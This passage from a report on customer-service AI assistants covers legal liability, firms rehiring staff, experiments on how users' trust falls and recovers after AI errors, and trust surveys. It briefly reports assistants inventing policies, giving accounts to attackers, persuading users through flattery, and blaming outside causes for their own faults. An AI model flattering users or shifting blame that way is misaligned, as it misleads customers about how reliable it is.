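The law of agency deals with part of this objection. An agent's promise binds the principal only if the other person reasonably believed that the agent had the authority to make it. A customer who has worked to get a chatbot to offer a car for $1 does not believe that. Moffatt's belief was reasonable, because airlines do offer bereavement fares and a 90-day limit sounds like a real rule. Cases between these two are harder, such as when a customer receives an unusually generous but plausible refund offer and suspects a mistake.

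The objection is also weaker for actions than for words. When Meta's tool sent a reset link to a stranger, there was no promise to interpret. Calling the tool Meta's agent makes it harder for the company to blame the tool, but it does not establish how much money the account owner should receive for the loss. Moffatt could calculate the loss by subtracting one fare from another, but someone whose private messages a stranger may have read has no similar way to do so, and Meta could not determine what the attackers had viewed.

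Most operators rent their model from another company, so who pays in the end also depends on their contract, which may limit what the supplier owes if the model invents a policy. A small shop could therefore be fully liable to its customers for the errors of a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

### Companies that gave work back to people

Some companies have changed course without a lawsuit or a security breach. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

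Klarna kept using the assistant, though many commentators took the change of course as a sign that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the change. Klarna had evidently concluded that some customers needed a person, but saw no need for the assistant to do less. Both workload figures are Klarna's own estimates, and a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to make them large.

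In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said that its assessment had been wrong and let the employees keep their jobs.

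The bank misjudged how much work remained, but nothing in the dispute showed that the bot gave customers wrong answers. A bot can take over thousands of simple calls while the total workload still rises, for example because customers have more problems or the calls it cannot handle take longer. Before cutting staff, a company would need to know how many conversations the bot closes, how many customers still reach a person, and how long those customers wait.

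Neither company went back to its old system, and Meta kept nearly all its support products running even after the takeovers. So far, companies usually seem to respond to a failure by repairing or supplementing the assistant. That may be sensible, but it also reflects the money they have already spent and the savings they expect.

### How far these cases generalise

US state laws required Meta to report the Instagram breach, so there is an official count. Air Canada had no such duty to report how many other customers had received the same answer about bereavement fares. That answer is known only because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a few hundred dollars for more than a year, when most people would probably have accepted the coupon.

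Even with an exact count, the risk to an individual user is hard to estimate. Instagram has about three billion monthly users, so 20,225 accounts is roughly seven in a million, but the risk was much higher for people with short or famous usernames and much lower for those with two-factor authentication. A more useful way to judge the recovery tool would be to compare the takeovers with the number of people it helped back into their own accounts, and with the number of accounts that human staff gave to impostors before it existed. Meta's notices include neither number.

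A single case can help show why a failure happened. The letter to Nebraska identifies the check that failed, so any company with a similar tool can test its own. *Moffatt* is similarly useful because it shows which excuses a tribunal would not accept, even from a company with good reason to find a convincing one. However, published cases lean towards failures that leave a record. A customer who believes a wrong answer, pays the full fare and never learns about the discount would not know to complain.

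## Experiments on how people respond to an assistant's errors

Psychologists studied how people react to machines' mistakes long before language models existed, and their two best-known findings seem to predict opposite reactions. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them. If a shop's assistant gives a customer a wrong delivery date, algorithm aversion predicts that she will stop using it, while automation bias predicts that she will believe the next date too.

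### Algorithm aversion, automation bias and calibrated trust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Participants in their experiments chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the person. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But according to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, aversion depends strongly on the task, and people who are not experts in a subject often give an algorithm's advice substantial weight.

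Much of the early research on automation bias took place in flight simulators. Pilots sometimes followed a wrong recommendation, and sometimes missed a problem because the system raised no alarm. Similarly, an employee of the shop might approve a fraudulent refund because the assistant recommended it, or overlook a suspicious change of address because the assistant did not flag it.

The same person can show both algorithm aversion, which follows a mistake she has seen, and automation bias, which keeps her from looking for mistakes. How people respond to an unreliable assistant may therefore depend mostly on how often they discover its errors.

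Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the usual starting point for deciding how users should respond to an assistant's errors. They distinguish trust from reliance and argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust. They also consider resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in ability. Resolution is poor when a user trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Trust also varies in specificity, since it can attach to one function of a system or to the whole of it.

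If the goal is calibrated trust, a fall in trust after an error may be an improvement. But in many experiments on apologies and explanations, any rise in trust counts as a success, whether or not the assistant's reliability justifies it.

### Whether people learn that the advice was wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how an assistant's past accuracy affects its influence. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for one of the answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong, or right half the time, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much this record affected the adviser's persuasiveness.

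When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the model at first and reduced their reliance only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This result fits both older findings, since people showed aversion when they saw the errors and something like automation bias when they did not.

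The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so participants could seldom notice the model's errors from their own knowledge. A customer would notice if an assistant named the wrong kettle in her order, but she is probably in much the same position as the participants when it explains an exception to the returns policy.

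The model persuaded people far more often when it could argue for its answer in conversation than when a line of text just stated the answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best. The 123 participants in the first experiment were psychology students with an average age of 21.6. Older customers with money at stake might check more carefully, but that would help only if they had something to check the answers against.

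A shop can supply some of this feedback itself, for example by having its payment system email a receipt for every refund. A customer who is told about a refund but gets no receipt will soon know that something went wrong. Customers get no such signal when an assistant explains the law wrongly or misses a discount, so it could keep making these mistakes without losing anyone's trust.

### How far trust falls and how fast it returns

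In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The researchers planted a single visible error, in the third answer. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

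Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. The recovery followed a logarithmic curve, so each further correct answer added less than the one before. On such a curve, half the gain between the first and the seventeenth correct answer after the error comes by about the fourth. Participants still expressed distrust in their comments, even though the model had made no more mistakes.

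Some loss of trust was reasonable. A simple statistical rule for someone who knows nothing about a system in advance estimates its chance of being right as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *s* is the number of correct answers among the *n* seen so far. After two correct answers the estimate is 75%, and after the error it falls to 60%. Three more correct answers bring it back to 75%, and by the end of the experiment, with 19 correct answers out of 20, it has reached 91%. Distrust that lasts through 17 correct answers is therefore hard to justify from the model's record, though participants may have brought in doubts from elsewhere.

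Each participant also received one of three aids: a confidence score with the answers, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three. Every participant received an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether the aids helped equally or not at all. With about 23 people per aid, it could also easily have missed a modest difference between them.

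Martell and colleagues conclude that early errors may damage trust "irrevocably". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a single session of trivia questions. A customer who relies on an assistant for months has many more chances to revise her opinion, and she may forget the mistake.

#### Mistakes by a machine and mistakes by a person

People seem to forgive a human expert more easily than an AI system. A summary of the research paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence* by the consultancy OwnYourAI describes two studies in which participants judged people's weight or attractiveness. An adviser, presented as either an AI system or a human expert, gave several accurate estimates and then a badly wrong one. In some versions, the adviser then apologised.

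The researchers measured reliance by the weight that participants gave to advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg from the adviser and settles on 70 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.5. After an error and an apology, the weight participants gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI system and by 0.34 for the human expert. Their stated confidence in the advice showed no such difference.

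Reliance fell for both advisers, and only slightly more for the machine. The difference may be due to people expecting more of a machine at the start, so that its mistakes lower their trust further. In the last of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and that a good record helped the models more. The drop in reliance on the AI system was also larger for weight than for attractiveness, which fits this explanation, because people probably expect a machine to be good at judging measurable things.

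An experiment with education experts found the opposite. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos's *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (2026), experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they were told came from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks remained 22% further from the fair mark if they believed the score came from AI rather than a person. These experts had to find the error themselves, while the error was obvious to the participants who estimated weights. The difference supports the idea that people judge a machine's mistakes harshly once they see them but are too lenient before that.

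### Apologies and explanations

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an apology is enough. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a simulated online shop's customer-service assistant that either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. The assistant then did nothing about the error or tried one of four remedies. Two were human-like: apologizing, and asking the customer where it had gone wrong. The other two came from research on explaining AI decisions. A "local explanation" showed how strongly each word had influenced the assistant's interpretation, and "counterfactual options" let the customer choose from other possible interpretations.

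The apology, the local explanation and the list of options all raised trust compared with doing nothing. Asking the customer to find the error did not, perhaps because it gave the customer more work. The human-like remedies as a group did about as well as the technical ones. But in the weight and attractiveness experiments that OwnYourAI summarises, a simple apology from the AI system did not significantly repair reliance or confidence.

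Both sets of experiments included a group that received no apology, so the choice of comparison group alone doesn't explain the conflicting results. The errors were also different. A customer whose request the assistant misunderstood can rephrase it, and an apology shows her that the assistant has registered the problem. A bad estimate of someone's weight suggests that the next estimate may be bad too, and an apology does nothing to improve it. The measures differed as well, and people can report more trust on a questionnaire without relying more on the adviser's estimates.

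TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a later study by Konopka and Wiesche with 261 participants. Human-like and technical remedies restored stated trust to a similar degree, but people went on using the assistant significantly more often after the technical explanations. A company that only asked customers how they felt would have missed this difference. Whether continued use was good for them depends on whether the assistant then got things right.

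It is clearer which apologies people prefer than what effects the apologies have. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user, and chose between two apologies at a time. All three types of apology included "I'm sorry" and the same correction. The rote apology contained nothing else, the explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and the empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake had caused.

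Overall, participants preferred apologies that explained the error, and this preference was clear when the chatbot had confused time zones in a booking. When it had recommended nursing or teaching to a woman who wanted to solve problems, they preferred an empathetic apology, because some read the explanation about biased training data as an excuse. They had no statistically clear preference when the chatbot had invented a research paper. Many who chose the rote apology liked it because it was short.

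An apology that people prefer does not necessarily restore their trust. The mistakes did not harm the participants themselves, and the chatbot's correction always worked, after which Alice thanked it. When asked about future trust, participants were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after the invented paper or the biased advice, so the kind of mistake may matter more than the wording of the apology.

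#### Where the assistant puts the blame

An assistant can also say whose fault the error was when it apologises. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of 37 people, participants found agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. In the weight-estimation studies that OwnYourAI summarises, however, reliance recovered better when the AI system blamed the information people had fed into it than when it blamed its own limitations.

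Kim and Song (2021) offer a possible explanation in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*. In their investment game, 193 people received stock-market advice from an agent that seemed either human-like or machine-like. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, human-like agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents did so better when they blamed outside causes. If people think a machine's abilities are fixed, they have little reason to expect it to improve after it admits that it is not good enough, but an outside cause such as bad data might be a one-off.

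A chat assistant writes like a person, but most people know it is software, so it is hard to say which result applies to it. Either way, a company should not choose how to explain an error by the explanation's effect on trust. OwnYourAI says that blaming an outside cause for an internal fault might be permissible in some cases, such as to keep the user of a navigation aid calm in an emergency. In a shop, blaming an outside cause would encourage customers to rely on an assistant that is likely to repeat the error.

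### Correcting the mistake

An assistant that discovers its own error can correct it as well as apologise. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After small talk about topics such as favourite dishes, Drew made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

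All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. Their opinions of Drew differed, as these average ratings on a seven-point scale show.

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging the chatbot's credibility, but their results support a narrower claim. They compared the three groups' ratings of Drew after the correction and do not report ratings from before the error, so Drew may have lost credibility in every group and lost less when it corrected itself. The study also had no group in which the error went uncorrected. The statistics imply that the main comparisons covered about 102 of the 120 participants.

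Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty or as evidence that Drew was learning. They could not test whether Drew was learning, because the conversation ended before Drew could repeat the mistake. An assistant can correct one answer without changing in any lasting way.

Friendliness had mixed effects. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more. This link disappeared when the correction came from another source. The same rapport could also make an error more convincing. One participant in the web-page group recalled that Drew had seemed credible, but "that was probably because he was so pleasant". Another, in Dr. Kerry's group, later decided that the friendliness had been a cover for lying.

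Experiments with physical tasks also suggest that an assistant should admit its errors. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. They trusted it significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it kept quiet, and an early admission tended to work better than a late one. Participants could notice a wrong brick themselves when the next piece didn't fit, so silence would probably have damaged trust less if the mistakes had been harder to see.

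Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again*, had 54 people work with a robot that failed several times. Participants gave higher ratings to robots that showed awareness of a failure than to those that did not. Repeating the same kind of failure reduced trust less than making different kinds, perhaps because people could learn what to expect. This fits Lee and See's idea of specific trust, in which a person who knows that a robot drops things can still rely on it to plan.

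These remedies only work if the assistant or the company finds the error. Researchers know where the mistake is because they planted it, but a real assistant that has misread the returns policy will often be just as confident when asked to check, and may "correct" an answer that was right. Sen and Lee's results therefore give a company good reason to announce known errors through the assistant that made them, but they don't show that telling a model to correct itself more often would make users better informed.

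#### Repeated mistakes

Most experiments on trust repair include only one error, while a regular user may encounter dozens. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes a study that tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After three mistakes, none of them fully restored people's trust in the robot. The article presents this as a lost opportunity, because people may give up on robots that could have improved. Their distrust could equally be good judgement, since repeated apologies give people little reason to trust a robot that keeps failing.

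Some researchers want to match the remedy for an error to the customer. A University of Strathclyde thesis, *Trust repair strategies in conversational search* (2026), used three experiments to study a financial chatbot's factual errors, misunderstandings and delays. Empathy and personalised content protected trust against minor failures. A statistical model that took account of users' personalities predicted with 73.4% accuracy whether an apology, compensation or an explanation would be most effective. A bank that used such a system would be collecting psychological information to keep customers' trust after its own mistakes, and some customers would surely object if they knew.

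### How well people notice errors on their own

Language models usually present right and wrong answers in the same fluent style. Many products show an explanation or a summary of the model's reasoning, which might help users spot mistakes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people's trust in wrong answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every answer they judged correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and four other groups of 25 each also saw a different kind of explanation.

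The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column is calculated from the researchers' published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
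| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. That slightly understates the value of the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. Each figure is based on roughly 100 judgements, so chance could account for most of the differences in the last column, including the apparent advantage of showing both sides. The finding that everyone did poorly is more secure. Even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, and every group accepted about half of the wrong ones.

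The paper also reviews other experiments with similar conclusions. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its standard explanations. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues, working with an older kind of AI system, found that a confidence score helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

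Looking for faults doesn't necessarily help either. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to investigate whether a chatbot gave unfair or otherwise problematic answers. The participants held 551 conversations and often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they trusted the chatbot more afterwards, whether or not they had found problems. A modest increase in trust is reasonable for someone who tests an assistant a few times and finds nothing wrong. The increase among people who did find problems suggests that they judged the chatbot largely by how useful and capable it seemed.

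#### The Oxford medical trial

Users can also get a wrong result from a model that could have given them the right one. In a randomised trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford, members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a language model, and the others used any source they chose.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified the conditions far more often than people using the same models did. People with a model did no better than those without one. Some users left out important details when they described the problem. The models also gave both good and bad suggestions, and users did not reliably pick the good ones.

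The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. Still, the trial is strong evidence against judging an assistant by what its model can do on its own. Neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted the failures, which is a serious concern for benchmarks such as τ-bench that rely on simulated customers.

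The result also shows that people can rely on an assistant too little as well as too much. Some ignored the model's correct suggestion and others accepted a bad one, and both groups ended up with the wrong answer. Telling everyone to trust the assistant less would have helped only the second group.

### Warnings

Many assistants display a small-print warning that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “AI Can Make Mistakes”*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better for people seeking health information. They showed 116 people only the usual warning and gave 384 others a series of cards that described specific risks with example conversations. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained how language models produce such errors.

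After seeing the cards, participants' average trust in language models for health information was 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 in the group that saw only the small print. Warnings specific to health lowered trust more than general warnings did. Explaining the causes of errors made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers had hoped the cards would also make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. Confidence was about the same with the cards (3.85) as without them (3.97). Many participants wrote that they would be more careful or verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

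The results differed by how much participants knew about language models. Without the cards, those who knew least trusted the models most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants, but only the better-informed became more confident in their decisions. This suggests that a warning is easier to use if a person already has some idea of how the system works.

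The effect also varied by task. Participants became less inclined to prefer a language model over a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition or impairment. They still preferred the model for emotional companionship, where warnings about false facts may seem irrelevant.

Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes only once, straight after the warning. Participants did not have to decide whether to act on a particular answer, so the study cannot show whether the cards would have prevented a bad decision. Three experiments in a medical setting, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), come closer to testing this. Warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's biases in their own decisions. A warning can therefore change behaviour, at least when people read it shortly before a task in which the errors occur.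 A permanent line under a chat window, which regular users have seen hundreds of times, is a much weaker reminder.

For a shop, a warning tied to the customer's decision would probably be more useful than a general one. When a customer asks about an exception to the returns policy, the assistant could link to the rule and advise her to get written confirmation before she sends the item back. She would then know what to check, unlike most of the participants who resolved to be careful.

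### Trust ratings and behaviour

Most of the experiments on repair depend on questionnaires, which are inexpensive but may not predict behaviour well. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' trust in a diagnostic system explained only 5.8% of the variation in how much they changed their judgements to follow its advice. Those with more trust were better at accepting correct advice when they had been wrong, but worse at rejecting wrong advice when they had been right. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a trust rating alone whether trust helped or harmed the dermatologists' decisions.

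The stakes were also low in most of these experiments. Participants lost nothing by believing a false statement about spinach, and the largest bonus for judging exam answers was $2. With more to lose, people might check more carefully or abandon an assistant sooner. They might also rely on it more if they were anxious and had no one else to ask, for example when locked out of an account late at night.

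Paid online participants are used to reading instructions closely, know that researchers may be watching for something, and finish the task they are given, whereas customers skim and can close the window and call the company instead if they are dissatisfied. A company could learn more by randomly assigning its customers to different responses after a confirmed error, then recording who came back, whether they checked the next answer and whether their problem was solved. T-Tech's eight-day comparison of two assistants shows that a company can run such a test on thousands of conversations, though it measured the assistants' performance and not how customers reacted to mistakes.

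### When the assistant leaks data

These experiments tested how people respond when an assistant gives a wrong answer, misunderstands a request or drops something. None tested how people respond to a security breach or a data leak, so the results are a poor basis for predicting, for example, how the owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts would regard Meta's support assistant.

Research on trust between people gives some reason to expect a different reaction. Sen and Lee draw on a distinction between failures of competence, such as a mistake, and failures of integrity, such as dishonesty. The most effective way to repair trust after a failure of competence is to show that one can find and fix the problem. A leak could look like either. Customers might see a missing software check as an honest mistake, but think worse of a company that gave an assistant access to private data it did not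 need, or that was slow to tell them about the leak.

Fixing a privacy leak also achieves less than correcting a factual error. A customer who was given the wrong delivery date has the right one once the assistant corrects it, but if a stranger has read her messages, a repair can't undo that. She also has to take the company's word that the leak is fixed when she has most reason to doubt it.

Researchers could study how people respond to a data breach without exposing anyone's real data. Participants could use a test account with invented messages for a few weeks and then receive notice of a simulated breach, with different explanations for different groups. They would need to measure trust in the assistant and in the company separately, because a customer might still believe the assistant's delivery dates but refuse to give the company her new address.

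## Surveys of trust and what people do

Unlike most experimenters, pollsters can question thousands of people chosen to represent a whole country, but their results depend heavily on which kind of trust they ask about. For example, a customer might believe a shop's AI assistant about a delivery date but distrust the company that built the model and refuse to let the assistant spend her money.

### Answers, products, companies and actions

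About half of the people who encounter AI-generated search answers trust them, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries. A third consistently click through to the sources, and 28% rarely or never do. Many say they check answers about health and politics against other sources.

Only a minority of Americans express much trust in AI's judgement. In YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026), 23% of US adult citizens said they trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% said the same about unbiased decisions. The poll surveyed 1,099 people between 31 March and 2 April.

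Some of these respondents may not have been thinking of chat assistants. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. A question about trust in "AI" therefore combines opinions about very different things.

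Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measures net trust in AI brands, which is normally the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In the US, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the year. Elon Musk's xAI lost the most, 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained six points.

Companies and their leaders score poorly on trust. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports Pew's findings that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 59% distrust companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About seven in ten expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expect AI to make it more secure.

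Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that distrust extends to the executives who promote AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll from the same month that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of nine executives, at 35%, while 69% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman. Someone can distrust Altman and still believe ChatGPT's answer about a recipe, and Pew's results suggest that many young people similarly use chatbots despite misgivings about AI. Adults under 30 are more negative than older people about AI's effect on society, although younger adults use chatbots more.

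Trust is lowest when the assistant would act without asking. In December 2025, 18% of British adults told YouGov that they trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports that 74% of UK consumers had used AI recently but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI. EY advises companies on AI governance, so it benefits from a finding that people want more oversight, but YouGov's similar result makes the finding more credible.

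### Two headlines that seem to clash

In June 2026 the consultancy Accenture claimed that 74% of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend. In August its competitor McKinsey put trust in generative AI below 40%, so the two figures cannot measure the same thing.

Trust in generative AI as a source of shopping information "is below 40 per cent", according to McKinsey partner Danielle Bozarth. webindia123's *Trust levels for generative AI drops below 40%* (2026), which quotes her, describes this as a fall, but she gave no earlier figure. She added that consumers were using more sources of information while trusting each of them less. Among younger shoppers, even recommendations from family and friends scored poorly.

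Accenture's figure compares people's trust in AI agents with their trust in friends, without measuring how much they trust either. A customer who rates a friend's shopping advice three out of ten for trustworthiness and an AI agent's advice four trusts the agent more, but she would probably tell McKinsey that she doesn't trust generative AI. If many people have little trust in their friends' shopping advice, both headlines could be accurate.

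Hale (2026) also reports in *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* that one in ten consumers already trust agents to complete purchases without their approval. This figure is much less striking than the comparison with a best friend but more useful to a shop, and it is close to the low British figures for letting AI act alone.

Both consultancies sell advice to retailers. A finding that shoppers trust AI agents encourages retailers to invest in AI, but a finding that shoppers distrust AI and use it anyway can do the same. The McKinsey podcast also discussed how companies should present product details so that AI systems can interpret them. Commercial interest probably affects which figure the consultancies put in the headline more than it affects the survey answers.

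### Trends among the public

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and using the same question makes the answers comparable over time. *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that the share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%. Concern is not the same as distrust, however, since a person can fear for her job because she thinks AI will do it well.

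Opinion has moved differently in other countries, so American and British polls alone give too gloomy a picture of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using questions that the polling company Ipsos repeats internationally, reports that the share of people who think the benefits of AI products outweigh the drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59%. Morning Consult found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market it tracks, and that distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

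Politics can also change survey answers even when the assistants stay the same. Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 how confident people were that the US government would regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence rose only from 62% to 67% overall, but it fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Supporters of both parties use the same products, so the difference probably reflects their opinion of the government in office.

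Trust in AI companies may also depend on political views. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had hardly differed. A fall in trust in these companies is therefore weak evidence that customers have had bad experiences with assistants.

Chatbot use grew over the same period. In Pew's surveys, 34% of US adults said in 2025 that they had ever used ChatGPT, and 44% said in 2026 that they currently use it. Switching from past to current use would tend to lower the figure, so the growth is probably real.

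### Developers' trust in AI tools

Software developers are the best-known example of rising use and falling trust. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys them every year. The table combines its figures from *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2024 figures for trust and distrust come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and Tech Brew (2025), and the 2026 figure for use comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

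| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View them favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 43% | 33% | Different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of their output | 31% | 46% | Different question |

Stack Overflow announced in 2026 that more than 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The increase comes from a change in the question. In 2025 developers rated their trust in the accuracy of the output, from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose from these statements instead:

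| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the total for the four statements that begin "I trust it". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose the first statement in 2026 without changing her mind. Output that a developer can easily check requires little trust, so the 48% who trust AI for such output are hardly expressing trust. Excluding them, about 39% of developers trust AI for at least some work. That figure still can't be compared with the 33% from 2025, so the survey does not show whether trust rose or fell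 in 2026.

The fall between 2024 and 2025 is also less certain because, as Stack Overflow notes, its survey added a neutral answer in 2025. That change alone is unlikely to explain the result, since a neutral answer should reduce both trust and distrust, yet distrust rose by 15 points.

A change in who answered could explain more of the fall in trust. In 2025 almost as many people answered the trust question as the question about use, so the trust figures must include people who do not use AI tools. About 16% of respondents neither used the tools nor planned to. If all of them distrusted the tools, 39% of everyone else trusted AI's accuracy and 35% distrusted it, which is much closer to the 2024 results. The size of the fall therefore depends on whether the 2024 survey also asked non-users about trust.

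The sample is also not random. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Participation fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, and those who dropped out may differ from those who continued. Stack Overflow also sells its archive to AI developers as a way to make their products more trustworthy, so it has an interest in the finding that 93% of developers consider it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources.

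### Why people use tools they do not trust

The most convincing explanation for why developers use assistants they distrust is that developers can check the output by running the code. Suppose a task takes a programmer 30 minutes by hand, while asking an assistant and testing its answer takes five. If the assistant fails half the time and she then does the work herself, the task takes her an average of 5 + ½ × 30 = 20 minutes, a third less than doing it by hand every time.

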